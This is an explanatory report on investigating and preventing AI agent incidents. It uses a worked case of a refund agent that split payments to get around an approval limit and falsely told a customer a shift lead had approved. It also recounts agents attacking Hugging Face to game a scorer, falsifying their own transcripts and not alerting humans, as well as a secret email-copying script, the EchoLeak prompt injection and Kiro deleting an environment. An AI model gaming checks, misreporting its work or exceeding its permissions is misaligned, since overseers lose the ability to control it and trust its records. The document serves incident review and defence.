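One disclosure since then suggests a lower threshold for telling the public. On November 18, OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that the incident had happened a few weeks earlier. A rule that required disclosure only after actual harm would not have covered it, because no email was sent to the unauthorized recipient.

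### Legal deadlines

The laws written for AI set short reporting deadlines, but only for serious events. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report such incidents, and a deployer that identifies one must inform the provider immediately. Because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules, Article 73 will have little practical effect before December 2027.

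California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, with a shorter reporting deadline.

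Data-breach laws apply much more widely, since they cover ordinary companies whether or not AI was involved. The GDPR covers any security breach that exposes, alters or destroys personal data, while California's breach law covers listed types of sensitive data, such as Social Security numbers and medical information.

| Law | Who has to report | Deadline | Mistaken refund | Mistaken email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
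| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | No | No, barring serious harm |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | No | No |
| GDPR | The organization that controls the data | 72 hours to the regulator, unless risk to people is unlikely; affected people without undue delay if the risk is high | No | Yes, if it exposes someone's personal data |
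| California breach law | The business that holds the data | 30 days to affected residents | No | Only if it exposes listed data |

None of these laws would require the retailer to report the five refunds, or the false email, because it went to the right customer and revealed nobody's data. The email in Nian and colleagues' example, in which an agent disclosed something it should not have, might have to be reported. If it contained another customer's address and medical complaint, a company under the GDPR would probably have 72 hours after learning of the mistake to notify the regulator. The company can send what it knows and add the rest later, which Article 73 also allows.

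The retailer should still write to its customer promptly, since he may be about to spend money that it wants back.

The laws are also a poor fit for the large incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". The text of SB 53 mostly supports him, since nobody has reported a death or injury, though lawyers could argue about its deception clause. California brought its case under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws.

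In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic's strongest duty comes from a different part of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. Türkiye Gazetesi's *OpenAI ve Anthropic'e soruşturma! 700'den fazla ajan kontrolden çıktı* relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies.

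Breach laws have another weakness when one company's agent enters another company's system. They require the organization that holds the data to notify those affected, and its deadline generally starts when it learns of the breach. When Anthropic found the April intrusions, the organizations it had entered did not know about them. Any customers whose data was taken could learn of it only after Anthropic chose to tell those organizations.

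## Finding the causes in an incident review

Once the retailer has turned off the refund tool and written to its customer, it can hold an incident review to find out how $480 left the account without approval. The review produces a written explanation and a list of what has to change. Some of the people who know what happened also made the decisions under review, so the method has to make it safe for them to talk.

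### From plane crashes to software outages

Air accident investigators rarely accept "pilot error" as a full explanation. Ezell and colleagues base their approach to AI agents partly on aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann published in 2000. It sorts causes into unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision, and the organization as a whole. Suppose a pilot sets the wing flaps wrongly before landing. She had slept only four hours because a scheduler, short of reserve crews after the airline cut them, gave her a late flight followed by an early one. If the airline only retrains her, the next tired pilot may make the same mistake.

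Software companies have a related practice called the blameless postmortem, which engineers at Etsy and Google described publicly in the 2010s. After an outage, staff write down what they did, what they knew at the time and why it seemed reasonable. In return, the company promises not to punish honest mistakes. The reason is mostly practical, since an engineer who expects to lose his job over a bad command has a motive to leave it out of his account.

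The promise covers less than the word "blameless" suggests. If the engineer who released prompt 14 without permission thought new wording didn't count as a release, the promise would protect him, and the reviewers would ask why the software let anyone replace a prompt without a signature. The promise would not protect him if he knew the rule and hid the change, or if he later added a false approval to the log. It also doesn't change what the retailer owes its customers.

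This approach was not designed with AI agents in mind. The promise not to punish witnesses protects people who fear losing their jobs, and an agent has no job to lose. Blaming the agent is also the most comfortable outcome for everyone involved, so reviewers can avoid blaming any employee without learning what caused the incident.

### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three types. System factors come from how people built the agent and stay the same wherever it runs. Contextual factors come from the particular task and surroundings. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handled the task. They are the most immediate cause of an incident and result from the other two types.

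| Type | Where to look | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions, scaffolding | System prompts, scaffolding logs, technical documents, change logs |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information available | User's request, material the agent read, tool versions, settings and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making, execution | Reasoning traces, outputs and actions, with their times |

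The word "cognitive" describes flaws that an investigator can see in what the agent wrote or did, and doesn't imply a human-like mind. For example, a coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook some of the existing code (observation) or not realize that subscribers need to be billed every month (understanding). It might also build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making) or leave out error handling (execution).

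The evidence for cognitive errors is the hardest to interpret. In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, traces and actions can be evidence of all three types of cause, and no evidence points to cognitive errors alone. A misreading in a trace could come from poor training, an ambiguous prompt or a misleading web page, and investigators need change logs and tool records to tell which. For example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025. The company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem, which nobody could have worked out from the conversations alone.

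One worked example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose private data. From public information, an investigator can identify a contextual factor (the malicious email) and a system factor (the filters that missed it). The cognitive error is unclear. Copilot may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These errors would probably need different fixes. To determine which one occurred, an investigator would need the activity logs and the reasoning trace, neither of which is public.

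Ezell and colleagues accept that the categories can overlap, because they intend them as a source of hypotheses. A bigger drawback is that the three categories have no obvious place for supervision, which aviation's system treats as a separate level. For example, the retailer's head of payments suspended the weekly check of refunds, which was not part of the agent's design or its task. A company using the framework should add a fourth category for decisions like this.

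### Reviewing the refund case

The retailer's review begins with a timeline, and each entry needs evidence. The timeline has to start well before April 14, since most of the decisions that mattered came earlier.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| February 11 | An engineer builds the payment check from a request that reads "$100 limit" | Work ticket |
| March 20 | The head of payments suspends the weekly check of refunds | Release log |
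| April 2 | An engineer extends the agent to every region without approval | Release log |
| April 9 | The same engineer replaces prompt 13 with prompt 14 without approval | Release log |
| April 14, 15:11–15:15 | The agent pays five refunds of $96 on order 58213 | Audit trail and card processor |
| April 14, 15:16 | The agent emails the customer that a shift lead approved the refund | Mail server |
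| April 14, 16:40 | A shift lead notices the five payments | Her report |

Next, the reviewers identify which rule was broken. The last four payments broke the approval requirement in refund policy version 3. No rule covered the false email, so the reviewers record a gap in the rules instead of a violation.

Reviewers can start looking for causes in the reruns, where the agent exceeded the limit in 62 of 100 attempts with the original policy wording and in 9 with clearer wording. The ambiguous wording in prompt 14 is a system factor. The payment tool, which accepted repeated payments on one order, is a contextual factor. The agent's cognitive error was probably a misunderstanding, since it seems to have applied the limit to each payment. That misunderstanding doesn't explain the nine attempts that exceeded the limit with clearer wording, so the review should list those as unexplained.

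The email's wording came from prompt 14, which contains the sample message "A shift lead has approved your refund" for large refunds. The agent sent it without checking whether anyone had approved the refund.

Because the payment check ignored the order total, a new model, a careless employee or a thief with a stolen login could split a refund in the same way the agent did. In the reruns, a check per order stopped every excess payment, whatever the agent tried. A reviewer who stopped at "the model made a mistake" would be right, but could recommend only a better model, which would leave the payment check unchanged. Stopping at "the engineer made a mistake" would also end the inquiry too early, because someone else could release an unapproved prompt later.

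Reviewers also have to explain why nobody caught the problem sooner. The monitoring screen didn't group payments by order, and the head of payments had suspended the weekly check. He had the authority to suspend it, so the useful question for him is what he expected to replace it.

### Looking for similar cases

The on-call engineer had already found eleven other split refunds from the previous week. The reviewers extend the search back to March 4, when the agent went live, and count all orders with more than $100 in refunds to compare rates.

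| Period | Prompt and regions | Orders over $100 | Split without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4–April 1 | Prompt 13, one region | 100 | 0 |
| April 2–8 | Prompt 13, every region | 230 | 1 |
| April 9–14 | Prompt 14, every region | 190 | 11 |

Under prompt 13, the agent split refunds on 1 of 330 orders (0.3%). Under prompt 14, it did so on 11 of 190 (5.8%). The new prompt therefore made a large difference, while the expansion to every region made little. But the agent had already split refunds on one order under prompt 13, so going back to that prompt wouldn't solve the problem completely.

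The 5.8% is also far below the 62% in the reruns because the reruns repeated a single conversation, and something about that conversation must have made a split more likely. The reviewers read the eleven conversations under prompt 14 and find that ten of the customers wanted their money the same day, compared with about a fifth of customers whose large refunds the agent handled correctly. Shift leads were taking up to two days to answer approval requests that week, which may have contributed. The retailer can test this by changing the customer's message in another set of reruns.

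The reviewers should search for the false email separately. When they do, they find 63 messages that claim an approval nobody gave, most of them about single refunds below $100. They would have missed these if they had looked only for split refunds.

The review ends with actions. Each has one owner, a date and a way to tell whether it has happened.

| Action | Owner | Due | Evidence of completion |
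|---|---|---|---|
| Make the payment check add up refunds by order | Payments team lead | April 17 | A second $96 test payment waits for approval |
| Restart the weekly check | Head of payments | April 17 | Results of the first check |
| Rewrite the limit and the sample email | Operations manager | April 21 | Signed new prompt |
| Correct the 63 emails | Customer service manager | April 24 | Copies of the corrections |
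| Require the owner's signature for new prompts and regions | Engineering manager | April 30 | The release software rejects an unsigned change |
| Answer approval requests within four hours | Operations manager | May 8 | Response times for one week |

"Remind staff to be careful" is missing from the list because nobody could check whether it had worked.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

A few people can review twelve split refunds in a week. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine their behavior (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR tests what advanced AI systems can do and how they might cause harm, and Redwood Research studies ways to keep them under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,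 reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings and methods.

On July 29, the parties agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also set the review period, June 26 to July 13, although nearly all the evidence came from July 7 or later. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

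OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, but they spent six over three visits. On the first visit, they received about 280 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. To find out how much was missing, they took random messages from the board where the agents had communicated and looked in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity.

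For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some duplicates, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time the investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the collection, which now had about 1,300 transcripts. Any company can use this check. The retailer could pick 100 refunds at random from the card processor's statement and count how many appear in the evidence for its review.

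The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, so a two-day inquiry would have missed it.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for three people to read. The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes they did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It once described an agent's malicious submission to Hugging Face without making clear that the submission was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

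OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased other passages. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text.

Their main findings concern what the agents did and what they wrote about it:

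- About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.
- Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, which encouraged them to look for ways to cheat.
- They could already produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would read their transcripts and reject a dishonest solution. OpenAI had not in fact set up such a check.
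- Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Between three and six considered alerting a human, and none did.
- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. All those the investigators found were small tests.

The last finding is the least certain, because a more skillful falsification would be harder to detect. The investigators also could not rule out that agents had deleted messages after July 13 but before OpenAI copied the board.

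In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the investigation covered context and the agents' reasoning but almost no system factors. The agreed scope excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, safeguards and planned fixes. The investigators therefore have good evidence of what the agents did that week but little evidence of why these models were inclined to do it.

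### What the companies' own reviews add

OpenAI published its report on the same day, August 26. The investigators had not seen it, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

OpenAI's account starts in May and includes evidence about training. According to OpenAI, the research agents that started a new message board on July 8 had trained while an earlier board and internet access were available. Forlini adds that unintended communication between agents "rose sharply over the course of training" and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. These facts suggest that both training and impossible tasks contributed, although neither report tests how much each mattered.

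The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had the answers and mostly wanted information about the scorer. Both accounts may be true of different agents. If Wijk and colleagues are right about most of the agents, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

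OpenAI is less forthcoming about its staff. Its report says that on June 27 the people on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The report doesn't name the staff, which is normal in a blameless review, but such a review would still explain what they knew, which rule they followed and who could have overruled them. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to incidents of this kind. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, reports that the firm's experts still had questions about the standards and governance the industry should adopt.

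Forlini also points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents. The outside investigators describe the instructions in general terms, including a requirement to use only one specified weakness, but readers can't check whether the wording was ambiguous in the same way as prompt 14.

Anthropic investigated the causes of its own incidents in more depth. Its researchers reran the models from the original transcripts, examined the models' internal activity, and searched training records for a source of what they call biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on. They found examples in training, but the rate did not rise as training continued, and they could not identify a definitive root cause. In a separate test, adding more training exercises on good conduct reduced the problem. That result is useful for prevention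 but doesn't show what caused the problem.

The assessment also shows why a search for similar cases may need a second attempt. In August, before METR's outside inquiry began, Anthropic's staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR when they noticed a group that the July search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

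| | METR and Redwood | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope | OpenAI, by agreement | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Main subject | Agents' behavior, July 7–13 | Events from May, response and planned fixes | Models' behavior in three of four incidents |
| Reran the main model | No | Not available to its researchers, according to OpenAI | Yes |
| Evidence about training | Out of scope | Some | Searched, no definitive cause |

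### Who decides what investigators can see

Critics of the METR and Redwood investigation object that the investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents and relied on the other model involved to read the evidence. The company under review also chose the dates and the first set of transcripts.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, shortly before the investigation began, METR published a list of what it wanted investigators to have. The investigators had about half of what was on the list.

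| Access for a full inquiry | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Most transcripts for the agreed period, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |
| For deeper inquiries, retraining without parts of the data | None |

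METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. This is a fair defense of the August investigation as a first step. Anthropic's agreement with METR matches the list more closely because it runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It also lets employees share confidential information.

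Companies have reasons for limiting investigators' access. OpenAI cited intellectual property for many of its redactions. It also said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack, a sensible precaution because the model had broken into another company. When the investigators asked for broader data in early August, OpenAI replied that assembling all of it would take substantial additional time. The delay was acceptable, since OpenAI had supplied a nearly complete set for the agreed period by August 15.

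The drawback of redaction is clearer in a later METR study, which examined the pace of research at Anthropic rather than an incident. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

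METR had secured the right to tell readers that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under a stricter agreement, which let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But an unused veto still matters, because if a company blocked a critical review, the public might not find out that the review existed.

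Investigators can also feel pressure to stay on good terms with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on these relationships, and that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by worry that the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their conclusions, and their openness about the conflict makes the report more credible. The conflict also shows why it would help if someone other than the company decided when an inquiry takes place and who conducts it.

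A company that chooses its own investigator can reasonably remove a password or a trade secret from the report if the report describes what kind of information is missing. A veto on publication, or a scope that excludes the company's own decisions, is much harder to justify because it lets the company avoid an unwelcome answer.

### Candor and legal risk

A candid review can help the other side in a lawsuit. If the retailer writes that it suspended the weekly check and put nothing in its place, a customer's lawyer may quote that sentence as evidence of carelessness. California's law against blaming an autonomous AI increases this risk, because a defendant who can't use that argument may have to dispute what it could have foreseen. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already relies partly on what the state says the company admitted about losing control of its agents.

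A company's lawyers may therefore prefer "the agent behaved unexpectedly" to an account of who approved what. Outsiders rarely see the drafts, so there is little direct evidence of how often this happens with AI incidents. But Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

Companies often have lawyers commission the review, hoping that legal privilege will keep it confidential. In the United States, privilege can protect communications made to obtain legal advice, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. Courts can also reject a claim of privilege. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway. Keeping a review privileged also makes it harder to share with the engineers who have to fix the problem.

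The retailer would do better to keep two documents. The first contains the timeline, evidence, causes and actions. Its writers assume that a court may read it, so they state facts such as "the payment check did not add up refunds by order" and leave out legal conclusions such as "we were negligent". The second contains the lawyers' advice on what the retailer might owe. Lawyers can check the first document for legal conclusions and unsupported guesses, but should not remove facts. If a lawsuit is likely, the retailer also has to keep its drafts.

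Fear of legal consequences is a weaker reason to delay the repairs. US federal courts generally don't allow a later repair to be used as proof of earlier negligence, so fixing the payment check shouldn't count as an admission. This rule has exceptions, and it may not cover the review that recommended the repair.

Aviation gives incident reviews stronger protection. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although the parties can still use factual evidence about the accident. NASA also collects confidential reports of near misses and removes the names before sharing them. Lawmakers could similarly protect the analysis in an AI company's incident review, provided the company gives investigators the complete logs. If the protection also covered the logs, a customer with a genuine claim might have no way to prove it.

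## Turning findings into tests, limits and staged releases

The retailer did not train the model behind its refund agent and cannot retrain it, but it can change the model's inputs, check its requests, and restrict what the tools accept. Some of these fixes work only if the model follows instructions, so the table ranks them from most to least dependent on that.

| Fix | In the refund case | What has to go right |
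|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions | The prompt says that the limit covers the whole order | The agent follows the text |
| Checking model | Another model reads each request and looks for splits | That model notices, and the agent's wording does not mislead it |
| Approval step | A shift lead approves anything above $100 per order | The screen shows the true total, and she reads it |
| Limit in the tool | The payment software adds up refunds by order | The software is correct, and the agent has no other route to the money |
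| Removed permission | The agent can recommend refunds but not pay them | The agent has no other route to the money |

A commentary in SC Media draws the main distinction in this list, which is between instructions, such as a prompt telling an agent not to use the internet, and controls, such as a network that makes internet access impossible. Yue's order to wait was an instruction, and the OpenClaw agent deleted her email anyway. The consultancy Thoughtworks also recommends limits on the size and frequency of transactions, stored where the agent cannot change them.

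A checking model ranks low because it can share the agent's mistake. If both models read the same ambiguous sentence about a "$100 limit", both may wrongly apply the limit to each payment. An approval step avoids that problem but depends on people, who get tired of approving requests.

The ranking isn't an order of priority. Removing the permission is the safest fix, but staff would then have to issue 20,000 refunds a month. The retailer should improve the prompt's wording as well as enforce a strict limit in the payment check. In the reruns with the original prompt, the agent usually tried to split the refund even when the payment check blocked it, and in real use each blocked attempt would leave a customer waiting.

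### The new limit and the new email

The payment software now handles each request in this order:

1. It confirms that the card in the request paid for the order, so the agent can't avoid the limit by citing someone else's order.
2. It looks up everything already refunded or pending on the order, including refunds by staff. It takes these figures from the ledger, not from the agent.
3. It adds the new amount and pays if the total is $100 or less.
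4. If the total is higher, it looks for an unexpired approval that covers that total. Without one, it holds the request for a shift lead.

This check can fail when two $96 requests arrive at the same moment. The software may check both before it records either refund, and then both will go through. An engineer who tests one request at a time would never see this fault. To prevent it, the software has to lock the order until it has finished with the first request.

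The limit also doesn't cover a customer who makes false claims on five separate orders. A second limit, per customer per day, could send those claims to a person.

The agent chooses a template for the refund email, and the software fills in the amount and date from the ledger. The software includes the sentence "A member of our staff approved this refund" only if the approval log contains a matching approval. The agent must also be unable to add its own text to refund emails, or it could still claim that staff approved the refund. This makes the emails stiffer, so a customer who mentions a death in the family should probably get a reply from a person.

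### Regression tests

A regression test recreates the conditions of a past failure before each release to check whether the failure has come back. The retailer needs separate tests for the payment software and the agent. Apart from timing faults, the software gives the same answer to the same request, so one run per case is enough. The agent's behavior varies between runs, so each of its cases has to run many times.

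The customer's original message is too narrow a test, because an engineer could adjust the prompt until the agent handled that message and nothing else. The retailer should add variants:

- The customer asks for $101, or for $2,000.
- He asks for the money the same day.
- He asks for payments of less than $100 each.
- He writes that a manager has already agreed.
- A shift lead has already refunded $60 on the order.
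- He leaves and returns in a new chat.

Some cases should end in a payment, such as five $96 returns from five separate orders. Otherwise an agent that refused everyone would pass.

A program can generate further variants. On SE Radio (2026), the Amazon Web Services (AWS) engineer Marc Brooker discusses property-based testing, in which software tries many inputs and checks each result against a written rule. The retailer's rule could be "unapproved refunds on one order never total more than $100". Testers then don't have to guess which combinations of amounts and earlier refunds will break the rule.

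The tests should check the ledger and the outgoing mail rather than the agent's summary of what it did. They should also count blocked attempts separately. If a new prompt doubles the number of attempted improper payments, the agent has become worse, even if the payment software blocks them all.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the agent breaks the rule at an unknown rate *p*. The chance that *n* independent trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

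(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than this, a completely clean test would happen less than one time in 20. Drug researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

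The expected number of failures is the failure rate per request multiplied by the number of requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this calculation for language models.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 20,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 |

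After 3,000 clean trials, the agent could still fail about 20 times a month. The retailer would need 60,000 clean trials to bring that bound down to one failure a month.

It can reduce that number by testing only requests where the failure can occur. Only about 1,000 refunds a month take an order above $100, and the agent has no reason to split the others. If all 3,000 trials use requests that go above $100, the 0.1% applies only to those 1,000 refunds and allows about one split a month. This wouldn't work for the false emails, because most of them concerned small refunds.

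Tests that find no failures are also poor for comparing versions. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failures. If prompts 15 and 16 both pass 2,000 trials, the retailer can't tell from those results which is safer. The paper proposes altering the model so that the failure becomes common, measuring the failure rate in the altered model, and using it to estimate the original rate. This requires access to the model's internal word scores, which a company renting a model usually doesn't have.

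The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and test cases often aren't. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 conversations run 100 times each. In the worst case, a given conversation either always leads to a split or never does. The retailer then has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) cites a published OpenAI result that came from repeated runs of one task, and warns against treating such runs as independent trials in its calculations. A buyer learns even less from a vendor's claim of "0% failures" if the vendor doesn't give the number of trials.

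Reusing the tests causes a similar problem. If engineers rewrite the prompt until it passes, the result partly reflects how they tuned it to those cases. The retailer should keep some conversations hidden from the engineers until the final test.

Customers' requests also change, and the bound holds only for the mix in the test. Conversations from April won't resemble those in January, when people return unwanted gifts. Someone might also post a message online that gets the agent to misbehave, and hundreds of people might copy it. A rate measured on ordinary customers doesn't measure that risk.

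When a study finds no cases of an adverse effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. At the retailer, a test that checked only the ledger would have found no false emails, however many trials were run.

The retailer should therefore rely on the payment software's limit to protect the money. Tests of the agent matter most for behavior that no tool can block, such as giving a customer the wrong reason for a refusal.

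### Releasing in stages

A staged release exposes the agent to real customers gradually. The numbers below are examples that another company would have to set for itself.

| Stage | Entry condition | Stop condition | Who approves entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test replay, with no real money | The payment software passes its own tests | An unapproved payment above the limit, or a false email | Payments team lead |
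| Recommendation only, for two weeks | 3,000 clean replays from varied conversations | Errors in more than 1% of a checked sample | Operations manager |
| 5% of refunds, for a month | Results from the sample meet the 1% target | Any unapproved payment above the limit, or too many smaller failures | Operations manager |
| Full use | A month without a stop, and the weekly check is running | Same as above | Operations manager, with the head of payments' agreement |

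Any shift lead can stop the agent at any stage, but only the operations manager can restart it. Stopping should be easier than restarting because a mistaken stop creates only a few hours of staff work.

In the recommendation stage, the agent proposes each refund and a person pays it. At 8 to 33 seconds per decision, two weeks of decisions would take about 21 to 87 hours of staff time. The retailer can use those decisions to choose what to automate. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method for choosing which answers an AI can release by itself. Experts judge answers from a pilot. The organization decides in advance the highest acceptable error rate among the released answers and the acceptable chance that the pilot selects a rule that exceeds this rate. The method compares several rules and, of those that pass, picks the one that automates the most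 work.

At the retailer, the candidate rules might be to pay refunds automatically up to $50 or up to $100. The experts have to judge refunds that each rule would release, since an agent that is accurate on $20 refunds may not be accurate on $95 ones. Some experts should decide before seeing the agent's proposal, so that they don't just agree with it. This stage doesn't show how the agent reacts when the payment software refuses a request, so the replays have to cover that.

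The 5% share should be a random selection of orders. The retailer's original trial covered only one region, where the agent handled 100 orders above $100 without a split. By the 3/*n* rule, that result was compatible with a split rate as high as 3%. A month without failures at 5% would cover 1,000 refunds, which is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or about 60 failures a month at full volume.

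For smaller failures, the retailer can set a budget. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a maximum number of failures per 1,000 requests for each use of a model, counting a critical failure as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. With a budget of 5, one email with a false reason (2) and four late refunds (0.5 each) add up to 4, and the trial can continue. But under these weights, six late refunds count as much as one critical failure, so a single unapproved payment above the limit should stop the agent, whatever remains in the budget. The new check should make such a payment impossible, so even one means the check is broken or the agent has found a way around it.

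### What should reopen approval

An approval covers the system that the retailer tested. Ojewale and colleagues recommend giving version numbers to prompts, the document indexes an agent searches, tool definitions and safety policies, and recording who changed each one and when. The retailer can use the same list to decide when approval lapses:

- A new model version sends the agent back to test replay and through every later stage, because any of its behavior may have changed.
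- A new tool, or wider access to an old one, does the same.
- A changed prompt or policy document needs new replays and another month at 5%.
- A new region or type of customer needs its own period at 5%.
- The removal of a control needs replays without that control.

Running the replays automatically on every change takes little effort, and the operations manager can waive the month-long stage at 5% if the results stay the same. This compromise addresses an objection engineers will raise, that the full process is excessive for a spelling correction in a greeting. The manager could instead exempt such changes entirely, but then someone would have to judge which changes are minor.

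Because the retailer doesn't control when its vendor changes the model, its contract should require a fixed version and notice before the vendor withdraws it. Running a small set of test conversations every night may reveal unannounced changes. If the old model is withdrawn before the new one has passed its tests, the agent goes back to only recommending refunds. Approval should also expire after a set time, perhaps six months, since customers may have changed even if the software hasn't.

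### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, an outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also said that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them. The engineers using Kiro had not needed a second person's approval, although they normally would have.

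Amazon disputed the cause in a statement on February 20, 2026, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon called the event brief and limited to one of its two regions in mainland China, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

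They also disagreed about a second outage. Amazon called the claim that the outage had affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible, because a role with excessive permissions could have made the deletion possible and Kiro could have chosen to delete. The newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro, so the evidence on both sides has weaknesses. Amazon's internal postmortem might show what the agent did, but Amazon has not released it with its statement.

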